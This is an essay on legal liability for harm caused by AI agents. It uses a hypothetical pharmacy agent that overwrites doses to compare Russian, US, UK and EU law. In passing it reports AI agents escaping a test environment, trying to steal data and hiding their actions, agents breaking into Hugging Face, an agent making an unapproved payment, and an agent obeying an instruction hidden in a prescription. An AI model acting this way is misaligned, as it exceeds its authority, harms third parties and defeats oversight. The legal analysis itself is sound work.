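| General-purpose AI of medium risk | Owner | User | Developer |
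| Low-risk AI | User | Developer | Customer |

If the pharmacy chain commissioned its agent, the chain answers first, as the customer, because a wrong dose threatens health. If a reasonable pharmacy would have had someone check the changed doses, the chain was negligent and pays its $15 million. The developer answers second, but the matrix doesn't list integrators separately, so a court would have to decide whether "developer" means the firm that built the agent, the firm that trained the model, or both.

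The patients can recover the remaining $25 million only if they can pursue the next party when the first cannot pay in full. Kazantsev calls the scheme "subsidiary" liability, which in civil-law countries usually means that a creditor can turn to the next party if the first does not pay. On that reading, the patients could continue down the list to the developer. But if the court stops at the first party it finds at fault, they lose the rest.

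The parties would also argue about which category applies, even though the statute is meant to end arguments about responsibility. The model developer would say that an agent for handling orders is a tool for business operations, where the developer is only fifth on the list. The patients would say that it endangers health, where the developer is second. Kazantsev gives little reason for individual rankings, and some are odd, such as placing the regulator before both the customer and the developer for business tools.

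The reason for varying the order is economic. Kazantsev fears that nobody will buy AI systems if the law always presumes the owner responsible, and that few people will make them if it always presumes the developer responsible. This seems exaggerated. Many countries make a car's owner or insurer pay for accidents regardless of fault, and people still buy cars because insurance turns an unpredictable loss into a regular bill.

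The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, has a shorter list. It would let people sue both developers and deployers under federal law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could face claims for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. If "developer" meant the firm behind the model, the chain could leave the case and the patients could pursue a firm able to pay $40 million. If it meant only the integrator, the chain would have to stay, and the chain and the integrator could pay $17 million between them.

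### Shares by control, or the whole sum from anyone

Kazantsev also endorses a principle from a 2021 Russian report that the more control a party has over an AI system, the more responsibility it should bear. This seems fair between the firms. It gives the integrator a strong reason to lock the dose field, at least for liability up to the value of its assets, and does not make the developer pay for decisions it had no part in.

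Control is hard to measure, though, because there is no common unit for comparing the developer's training of the model, the integrator's choice of tools and the chain's decision about who would check the results. The patients would also be left with the integrator's $18 million shortfall.

Under joint and several liability, firms that can pay cover the shortfall left by those that cannot. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, proposes this in its *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states. According to the institute's summary (2026), courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with each party's final share based on its actual contribution. The developer of a frontier model would count as its manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.

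The developer objects that it bears $26 million of the loss although a court assigned it only 20% of the responsibility, or $8 million. A legislature can reduce this burden by dividing any unpaid share among the remaining firms. The chain and the developer would split the integrator's missing $18 million three to two, adding $10.8 million to the chain's $12 million and $7.2 million to the developer's $8 million. The chain would then owe $22.8 million but could pay only $15 million, so the developer would also pay the remaining $7.8 million. The patients would still get $40 million, and the developer would bear $23 million instead of $26 million. But the chain would lose everything it has, which may leave a town without a pharmacy.

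Joint liability helps victims most when a statute has already named the firms or made their liability easy to prove.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself, and a company must act as its "authorised self-driving entity". That company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers for whether the car continues to meet its safety requirements. It must have a good reputation and sound finances, and the regulator can fine it for breaking its obligations. The safety principles under the Act must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

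The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, they are generally immune from liability for offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They keep other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. They lose the immunity if the car signals them to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed.

The immunity covers offences, while an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must first pay the injured person, who does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

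A similar rule for pharmacies would have the chain's insurer pay the 20 patients and then seek repayment from the integrator. But Britain was able to build its scheme for self-driving cars on compulsory motor insurance, and a car can record whether it was driving itself when it crashed. Pharmacies have no equivalent authorisation scheme for ordering agents, and it may be harder to tell whether an agent or an employee made a particular decision. In 2025 the government was aiming to bring the full self-driving scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how it handles serious accidents.

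The European Union's rules instead look mainly to the producer, although the European Parliament once proposed strict liability for operators.

### Russia and the United States

Russia's draft AI law of March 2026 tied liability to fault, but legislators removed liability from the version they passed in July 2026. Victims must therefore rely on the Civil Code. As Kazantsev explains, its general rule excuses someone who caused harm only if they prove that they were not at fault. This would help the pharmacy patients, because the firms would have to justify their own conduct, but the patients would still have to work out which firm caused the harm. The Code also imposes liability without fault for harm from sources of increased danger.

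In the United States, members of Congress have proposed making developers answer for harm. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when the developers' agents cause harm. The pharmacy patients are such third parties, and the developer is the defendant they most need to be able to sue. In a supply chain with several firms, much would still depend on whether the law treated the integrator's product as the developer's agent.

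A bipartisan Senate proposal names both ends of the supply chain but covers only hacking. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the two tests in this AI Agent Accountability Act:

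- An operator, meaning the deployer, is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The bill followed a series of incidents. In one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and hid what they had done. When a company tests its own agents, it is both developer and deployer, so there is little doubt about whom to name. In the pharmacy accident, it is harder to decide whom to name because three firms were involved. The Senate bill would probably not cover that accident, since the agent had permission to edit the records.

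The bill also faces political opposition. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI czar David Sacks share Hawley's aim of holding developers financially responsible, but think existing liability law will do this better than new rules.

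### Dividing liability by who held authority

All these laws and bills assign responsibility by role. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes asking how the person and the agent divided the planning in the particular interaction. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes joint action in terms of plans that fit together. Two people painting a house, for example, each adjust to what the other is doing, and each knows that they share the aim. Yao does not think an AI agent can really share an intention. But agents imitate cooperation well enough that people trust them and check them less, and harm tends to occur where the imitation fails.

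Yao sorts interactions into three types and matches each to existing American law:

- In pure tool use, the person controls every step. Ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply.
- In collaborative planning, the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent makes a recommendation and the person carries it out. The first resembles hiring an independent contractor, and the second resembles a professional relying on a consultant.
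- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the person's goal with one that nobody approved. Yao compares this to a "frolic", where an employee abandons the job for private business and the employer stops being liable. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design.

In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao classes this as collaborative planning, because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. Heyneman had not approved the payment, so the main responsibility may lie with whoever let the agent make financial commitments without a spending limit or a request for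 confirmation.

Courts would classify the step that caused the harm by asking four questions about the agent's log. In the pharmacy case, the answers are fairly clear. The chain set an overall goal, to clear the backlog, and the agent's steps connect that goal to the overwritten doses. The agent had permission to edit the dose field, but it took a high-risk step that affected outsiders without asking for confirmation. This is collaborative planning with a means nobody approved, so liability falls first on the firm that gave the agent its abilities and left out the confirmation step.

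That firm is the integrator, which has only $2 million. If the chain had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority, it might share the blame, and the patients could recover up to $17 million. To recover the rest, they would need a separate finding against the developer. Yao accepts this limit and says strict liability, compulsory insurance or compensation funds are better at filling such gaps.

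The comparison with contractors also has a weakness. A client who hires a human contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's methods, but the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent has no assets, so Yao makes the developer or deployer liable in its place. That may be sensible, but it is a choice about who should pay that does not follow from contractor law.

The most useful part of Yao's proposal would require firms to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, permissions and approvals. If a firm's logs were missing or selective, a court could treat the gap as evidence of a defective design and make the firm disprove liability. Agents would also have to get confirmation before high-risk steps, show how uncertain their recommendations are, and check regularly that they are still following the user's goal. Nobody has yet tested the framework against decided cases, and Yao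 warns that users may habitually approve every request. But the logging duty would help victims under any of the four designs.

### Should the AI itself be a legal person?

A more radical idea is to make the AI itself the responsible party. Companies already own property and pay damages without having minds, and maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one option, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. If each agent had to hold its own insured fund, the pharmacy patients could claim against the agent without having to show which firm was at fault. The fund would still be there if the integrator went bankrupt, and it could also help if an agent kept running after the company that deployed it had closed.

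But an agent has money only if someone gives it some. Kazantsev points out that a penalty imposed on an AI system would in practice fall on its user, since a ban on running the system hurts the business that relies on it rather than the software. Firms could also assign their riskiest work to agents with small funds, as some companies now do with thinly financed subsidiaries. If the pharmacy agent held $5 million and its legal status protected the three firms from liability, the patients would lose $35 million. If its status did not protect them, the fund would be useful, but the law could get the same result by requiring the pharmacy chain to buy insurance.

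Kazantsev concludes that legal personality for AI is premature. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would rule it out and bar firms from arguing that a model "acted on its own". The case against personhood as a way to compensate victims is strong, because simpler means can provide everything it offers them. Whether an AI system might deserve rights for its own sake is a separate question.

### Criminal responsibility

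Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, since legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on recklessness or gross negligence instead, but they must then show that someone knew of the danger, or that it was serious and obvious. A developer may know that its model sometimes alters records but not know that a particular pharmacy has given the model access to doses.

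The Hawley-Murphy bill would lower this threshold. Before introducing it, Hawley described a standard of reckless design for AI firms and reckless deployment for users. But the test for developers that 葉 reports goes further, because "should have known" is the language of negligence. Most developers of advanced coding agents already know that their models can hack, so a case would usually depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy says that executives could face prison, which is a severe penalty for misjudging safeguards when engineers still disagree about which ones work.

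Another approach is to punish conduct that people clearly control. The Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence for an authorised company to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false or misleading information, and increases the penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A similar offence would let prosecutors charge the integrator if it had hidden tests in which the agent overwrote doses, without having to prove that anyone wanted the patients harmed. This is fairer than guessing at an intention behind the agent's behaviour, and it discourages the concealment that makes accidents hard to investigate.

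### When the named party lacks control or money

A large hospital group that the law names as responsible can bargain for a safer design, but a single pharmacy buying a standard subscription is less able to, and it cannot rewrite an integrator's product, let alone a frontier model. If the law names small deployers, they can pay the insurance premium or decline to use the agent, but they may have no way to make it safer. It is often better to name the integrator and require it to carry insurance, because it controls the agent's permissions, though only the developer can repair a fault in the model itself.

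Making sure the named party can pay is easier, since a legislature can set a minimum level of insurance or, like Britain, require a company to have sound finances before it takes on the role. This works for losses of $40 million but not for losses larger than any insurer will cover.

Contracts between the firms can then undo the legislature's choice by shifting the final cost. Suppose the law names the developer, but the developer's standard terms make the pharmacy chain reimburse it for any claim. The patients still receive $40 million, but the chain, which never saw inside the model, has to hand over its $15 million, and the developer bears only $25 million.

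The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts between businesses that pass a frontier developer's liability to others, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". A complete ban would also block some useful agreements. If the chain insisted on unrestricted access to the dose field against the developer's advice, its promise to cover the resulting claims would make it pay for the risk it chose. It would be better to void such clauses only where the firm taking on the liability could neither prevent the harm nor buy insurance against it.

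## The European Union's rules on who pays

The European Union has considered three ways to make someone pay for harm caused by AI and has enacted one. In 2020 the European Parliament wanted the operators of high-risk AI systems to pay without proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, instead proposed making negligence easier to prove, but it withdrew that proposal in 2025. The EU did enact a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products and now treats AI systems as products. It takes effect on 9 December 2026.

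### The Parliament's plan for operators

The Parliament's October 2020 resolution contained a complete draft regulation, which distinguished two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the risks of running a system and benefits from its use. A backend operator defines the system's features on a continuing basis and supplies data and essential support. In the pharmacy case, the chain would be the frontend operator and the integrator a backend operator. The developer might also be a backend operator if it hosted the model and kept updating it.

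Operators of any system on an official high-risk list would have been strictly liable, even if the AI had acted autonomously, and would have had to carry insurance. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable only for fault, but would have had to prove that they were not at fault. If there were several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable, with the final cost divided according to how much control each had.

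The plan's weakness was its low caps on compensation. They were €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses, and everyone harmed by the same operation of the system had to share them. Low caps make insurance cheap only by leaving victims to bear most of the loss from a large accident. Suppose the pharmacy accident happens in Europe, with the same amounts in euros. If the list included ordering agents and a court treated the overwriting as one operation, the 20 patients would share €2 million. Each would get €100,000, or 5% of the loss, and would need another kind of claim for the rest.

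Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, also criticised the focus on operators, since manufacturers have far more influence over how an autonomous system behaves.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission's proposal of September 2022 would have left each country's negligence law in place but changed what victims had to prove. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed that a firm had breached its duty if it refused.

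The main innovation was a presumption of causation. Someone injured by a careless firm's AI normally has to prove both that the carelessness affected what the system did and that what it did caused the injury. A court would have presumed the link between the carelessness and the system's output if the victim had shown three things:

- the firm had broken a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage;
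- its carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
- the output had caused the damage.

The firm could still have produced evidence against the presumption. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

This would have added little to the patients' claim against the integrator, because a lock on the dose field would clearly have stopped the overwriting. It would have helped more against the developer, because the patients would have had to show only that poor training was reasonably likely to have influenced the model's behaviour, rather than reconstruct how better training would have changed it. But they would still have had to prove that the training was careless, which is the hardest part of that claim.

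*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, concluded that adopting the proposal unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it. Bertolini argued that victims would have to prove so much to use the presumption that courts would go back to familiar national rules, while the directive would make it harder to adopt a better one.

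European Commissioner Jozef Síkela later told the Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make European business more competitive. The two explanations are compatible, since a deadlocked proposal is easy to drop.

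### When AI counts as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products released on 9 December under neither law. If the integrator released its agent on or before 8 December 2026, the 1985 law still governs it, even if the accident happens in 2028. However, a substantial modification counts as a new release, so a major update could bring an older agent under the new law.

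The definition of a product now expressly includes software. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version that legislators approved, this covers AI systems, whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. The pharmacy chain's agent can therefore count as a product even though the chain subscribes to it.

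The integrator might argue, though, that a wrong dose is just wrong information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. But the patients have a good answer, because the agent altered the records that staff used to fill prescriptions, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage through its execution. A chatbot that told a patient to take the wrong dose would be a harder case.

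The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the integrator had built its agent on such a model, the integrator would be liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work, and the patients would have no product liability claim against the model's developer.

### Which firms are manufacturers

The integrator is the agent's manufacturer. The developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model, and is also liable if the model made the agent defective. The patients can sue both, because the directive protects any natural person harmed by a defective product.

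If the developer is based outside the EU, as many frontier developers are, the patients can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. If they cannot identify any of these firms, they can ask a distributor for a name, and the distributor becomes liable if it does not provide one within a month.

The pharmacy chain is normally just a customer, so it owes nothing under the directive. But it would count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use, put its own name on it, or substantially modified it without the integrator's consent, and perhaps if it had commissioned the design. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing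 one or increases the risk. For example, if the integrator sold an agent that could only read prescriptions, and the chain's technicians found a way to let it edit them, the chain would answer for the modified agent.

### What makes the agent defective

The test is still whether the product provides the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court takes into account reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products, cybersecurity requirements and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. It also considers how safe the product was when it left the manufacturer's control, which may be years after the sale if the manufacturer keeps updating the software.

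According to the preamble to the European Union's rules, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The integrator therefore gains little by showing that nobody anticipated this overwriting. It also cannot rely on a warning in the manual, because listing possible side effects does not make a defective product safe.

The public can surely expect software that processes pharmacy orders not to change doses, and that alone makes the claim against the integrator strong. Expectations about the model are less clear. A general-purpose model that edits a file when its instructions and permissions allow it to is doing what most customers want. The patients would have to argue that a model sold for building agents should stop before making a change as dangerous as altering a dose.

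### Getting the evidence

Each patient can start by showing that the dose on the medicine's label differs from the one the doctor prescribed. That should make the claim plausible, which it must be before the patient can ask a court to order disclosure. The integrator would then have to hand over relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and the records of how its designers set its permissions. The developer might have to disclose its test results.

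Courts must limit disclosure orders to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. They can also require a firm to present its evidence in an understandable form. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, point out that a defendant may have to compile and classify material instead of just producing existing documents, which will be new to many firms in countries with little tradition of disclosure.

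The right to disclosure applies only against a defendant. The chain may hold the most useful logs, but it isn't a manufacturer, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The patients might have to sue the chain for negligence partly to see its records.

### Presuming a defect and its effects

The burden of proof stays with the patients, but the European Union directive eases it with several presumptions. The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

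- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The patients show that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Article 9 of the AI Act could eventually supply such requirements for high-risk systems.
- The patients show that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm. The legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes.

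If an ordering agent rewrites prescriptions while clearing a backlog, that looks like an obvious malfunction. The integrator would reply that the agent had permission to edit the field, but this is a poor excuse because the integrator granted that permission.

Once the patients have proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused their injuries if such a defect typically causes injuries of that kind. Poisoning from an overdose is a typical result of software that gets doses wrong.

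A further presumption matters most in the claim against the developer. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the victim need only show that the defect or link is likely. Courts in many European countries would otherwise require a high degree of probability. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain those workings to qualify. The patients could point to similar incidents with the same model, or repeat the task with dummy records and show how often the model altered them. They would probably still need an expert, and the developer could dispute both that proof was excessively difficult and that the defect or link was likely.

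### The defences

Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. For software, this defence is much narrower than it was in 1985. A manufacturer that can still update its product remains liable for defects caused by the software, an update, or a failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The development risk defence excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a firm's own ignorance is irrelevant. As with foreseeability in negligence, the outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the defect. A developer could describe it narrowly, as a particular trigger inside its model that nobody could have discovered.

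The developer's best defence is that a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design. The developer would say that its model worked normally and that the integrator had connected it to a dose field without a lock. The patients would reply that both designs were unsafe, because a better model would have asked before changing a dose. The directive is unclear about how courts should treat a defect with two sources.

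A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because an outsider contributed to the accident, so the firms' liability is the same even though the chain had no pharmacist checking the changes. Only carelessness by the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award. The patients have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the firm responsible. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product's release.

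### Which firm pays the patients

If the patients win against both the integrator and the developer, the two are jointly and severally liable. The developer would then pay the full €40 million, recover up to €2 million from the integrator, and perhaps seek a contribution from the chain under national law. If the developer's defence succeeds, the patients get only €2 million, or €17 million if they also win a negligence claim against the chain.

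So whether the patients recover everything or less than half depends on a dispute about the design of two pieces of software. The directive sets no minimum level of insurance. It bars caps on liability and contract terms that limit a victim's claim, but lets firms shift the final cost among themselves by contract. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable firms are insolvent. The Parliament's 2020 plan, by contrast, backed awards with insurance but kept them very small.

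The directive also covers a narrow range of losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It no longer deducts €500 from claims for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The chain could not claim for its corrupted records, because it is a company and uses them professionally. Sebastian Heyneman's agent cost him money but damaged nothing he owned, so a European in his position would also have no claim. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system would have no claim under the directive either, although other laws may help.

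### One directive, many national versions

A directive takes effect through national legislation, which most countries were slow to pass. By September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private firm. They have to ask courts to interpret existing law in line with it, or seek compensation from the state.

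Member states are not supposed to make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. The directive does let them exclude the development risk defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so. A developer sued there could not argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden also plan to drop the word "excessive" from the test of excessive difficulty, which would make it easier to qualify for the presumption. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, doubt that the directive permits this and expect claimants to choose the most favourable country. The Court of Justice may have to decide. The wording could matter a good deal in the pharmacy patients' claim against the developer, but very little in their claim against the integrator.

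### Is product liability enough?

In *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), Wagner welcomed the Commission's draft of the revised directive as a great advance, but questioned whether the EU needed a second directive for AI at this stage. The pharmacy case partly supports his doubt about the second directive, which has since been withdrawn. The patients could probably establish the integrator's liability without it, and the new rules on evidence give them a reasonable chance against the developer.

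Bertolini is much more critical, describing the revision as procedural changes that leave the main problem unsolved, because victims must still show a lack of safety and manufacturers keep the development risk defence. When an AI system causes harm despite careful design, there may be no defect, and the victim bears the loss. Bertolini also notes that claimants have brought few cases since 1985 and won even fewer.

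That record is a weak guide to the new law. Claimants under the old law had neither the disclosure rules nor most of the presumptions, and there may also have been few judgments because firms settled the strongest claims. The objection about defects is stronger. If an agent made one harmful mistake in ten million orders, far fewer than a human clerk would make, a court might reasonably decide that the public cannot expect greater safety. The injured patient would then get nothing from the manufacturer.

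Bertolini would instead impose strict liability for high-risk AI on a single operator, the party that controls the system and benefits economically from it. That operator would insure the risk, include the cost in its prices and could claim against others in the supply chain. Another version would name both the provider and the deployer, as the AI Act defines them. Victims would no longer need disclosure or presumptions, because they would not have to prove a defect or fault.

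The pharmacy patients might not benefit from the proposal. Their agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and if it were, the single operator would most likely be the chain, which has €15 million. Naming both the provider and the deployer would add the integrator and raise the total available to €17 million. Neither version would make the developer pay without a further claim, so the proposal would need compulsory insurance of at least €40 million to do better than a successful claim under the new directive.

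Another problem, according to Wendehorst, is that the AI Act's high-risk category combines systems that threaten people's safety with systems that threaten their rights, for instance by discriminating against them. Wendehorst thinks strict liability suits some physical dangers, most clearly those from vehicles, drones and large robots in public places. It works badly for a hiring system, because most people the system rejects have not been wronged. A court must first decide whether the rejection was unlawful, so liability for breaking specific rules is a better fit.

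This is a persuasive reason not to borrow the AI Act's list for liability. The list includes hiring tools, for which strict liability makes little sense, and probably omits an ordering agent that can poison people. A list for strict liability should start from the physical injuries a system can cause to people who have no say in its use.

### The October 2026 dispute

The European Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI governance. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the 2022 proposal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back, Stanciuc reports. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should escape the liability that the maker of an exploding phone charger faces. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead the Parliament's work on delaying parts of the AI Act, said the Socialists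 and Greens were living on another planet and argued that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

Van Sparrentak's comparison is less apt than it was, because the same directive will cover makers of phone chargers and AI systems from 9 December. But Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. According to Soares, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has pointed out that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. Síkela defended the Commission more carefully, relying on both the AI Act and the revised directive and claiming only that they cover certain aspects of liability.

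The dispute did not divide neatly into left and right either. Axel Voss, the German conservative who drafted the Parliament's 2020 plan, called for international inspections of AI, with compulsory testing before release and liability requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc notes that Altman did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

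Incidents of that kind are the best argument for further legislation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute described concern among members of the Parliament that the public and European businesses are not fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong. The revised directive offers a hacked business nothing, because it compensates only natural persons, and a model that escapes during a test may never have been on the European market. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help only if the business could first prove that the developer was careless. Van Sparrentak wants a broader act that also covers testing and development.

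## AI as a source of increased danger in civil-law countries

The European Union's new directive compensates people harmed by a defective product, so a patient poisoned by a well-designed AI agent's rare mistake may get nothing. Under an older rule in several civil-law countries, whoever keeps a "source of increased danger", such as a car, must pay for the harm it causes, even if it was not defective and the keeper was careful. Legal scholars in Russia and Belarus have argued that the rule also fits some AI systems, and Vietnam's government proposed writing it into the country's AI law.

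### Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code

Article 1079 of Russia's Civil Code is an exception to the ordinary fault rule. People and companies whose activities are especially dangerous to others cannot escape liability by proving that they were not at fault. The article lists vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity, nuclear energy, explosives, strong poisons and construction work, but these are only examples, as Бидянова (2023) notes, and courts can add to them.

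In 2010, Russia's Supreme Court defined a source of increased danger as any activity that makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it. The definition also covers using, transporting or storing objects and substances with the same properties. The court kept wording that the Soviet Supreme Court had used in 1986, as *Особенности гражданско-правовой ответственности владельца источника* (2022) recounts.

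A victim has to prove that they were harmed, that the source of danger caused the harm, and who was keeping the source at the time. In the pharmacy case, the patients would have to show that the agent, rather than a member of staff, changed their doses. They would still need the chain's logs to show this, but they would not have to argue over whether a reasonable pharmacy would have checked the changes. The chain also could not defend itself by saying that it had bought a reputable product and given it a sensible instruction, a defence that might succeed under the ordinary rule.

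### Who counts as the keeper

The keeper of a source of increased danger may be someone other than its owner. In May 2024 the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation (2024) considered a crash in which a man was driving his father's car. The father had signed a one-year authorisation for him to use it, but the son had no insurance. Lower courts made the father pay, reasoning that he could not properly hand over the car to an uninsured driver. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back, holding that the keeper is whoever had a legal right to use the source, actually possessed it and was using it when the harm occurred. An owner pays unless he proves that he lawfully passed possession to someone else, and insurance is only one piece of evidence on that point.

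In a second case, a company claimed almost 1.9 million roubles after a man driving a Toyota damaged its Lexus. The lower courts ordered his wife to pay the whole sum because the traffic police had registered the Toyota in her name. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation (2025) overturned that decision too. Registration does not establish ownership, and either spouse may lawfully possess property they own together.

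Under this approach, the pharmacy chain is probably the keeper of the ordering agent. Its subscription gives it a legal right to use the agent, much as a rental agreement would, and the agent was handling the chain's orders when the harm occurred. The employee who typed the instruction would not normally be the keeper, just as an employee who drives an employer's van is not the van's keeper.

Possession is less clear when software runs on someone else's servers. The integrator may host the agent and update it overnight, while the developer runs the model. Under Russian law, a customer who hires only a vehicle answers for accidents, but the owner answers for them if it also supplies the crew. A hosted agent looks more like a vehicle with a crew, because the supplier keeps running and adjusting it. If a court accepted that comparison, the integrator would be the keeper, and the patients would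 have a very easy claim against a firm with $2 million.

### The remaining defences

A keeper avoids liability by proving that the victim intended the harm or that it resulted from force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event that nobody could have prevented. A court can reduce the award if the victim was grossly careless, but it cannot refuse compensation for death or injury on that ground.

Kazantsev rejects the idea that parties in the chain could call the agent's unpredictable behaviour force majeure, because nobody would then answer for what AI systems do, and criminals could exploit the gap. Kazantsev points out that most motorists have only a vague idea of how their cars work but are still responsible for driving them. The definition of a source of increased danger supports the same conclusion, since if an activity counts as dangerous because people cannot fully control it, their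 lack of control can hardly be an excuse.

A keeper has a separate defence if someone unlawfully took the source, but if the keeper's own fault made that possible, the court can hold both liable. This defence suits stolen cars better than AI agents, because an attacker can make an agent misbehave without taking it from anyone. If someone hid an instruction in an electronic prescription and the agent followed it, the chain would probably have to pay, because it would still have been running the agent.

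### Robot vacuum cleaners and drones

The argument for including AI follows the 2010 definition closely. An AI agent chooses its own way of completing a task, its keeper cannot fully control that choice, and in medicine or transport a bad choice can injure people. Bogustov (2026), in *Trends in the Development of Tort Law and the Model Legislation*, adds that liability without fault has spread since the mid-20th century because new machines and industrial processes could injure people even when their owners had done nothing wrong. Bogustov thinks AI presents the same problem, and that a long supply chain also makes fault hard to establish.

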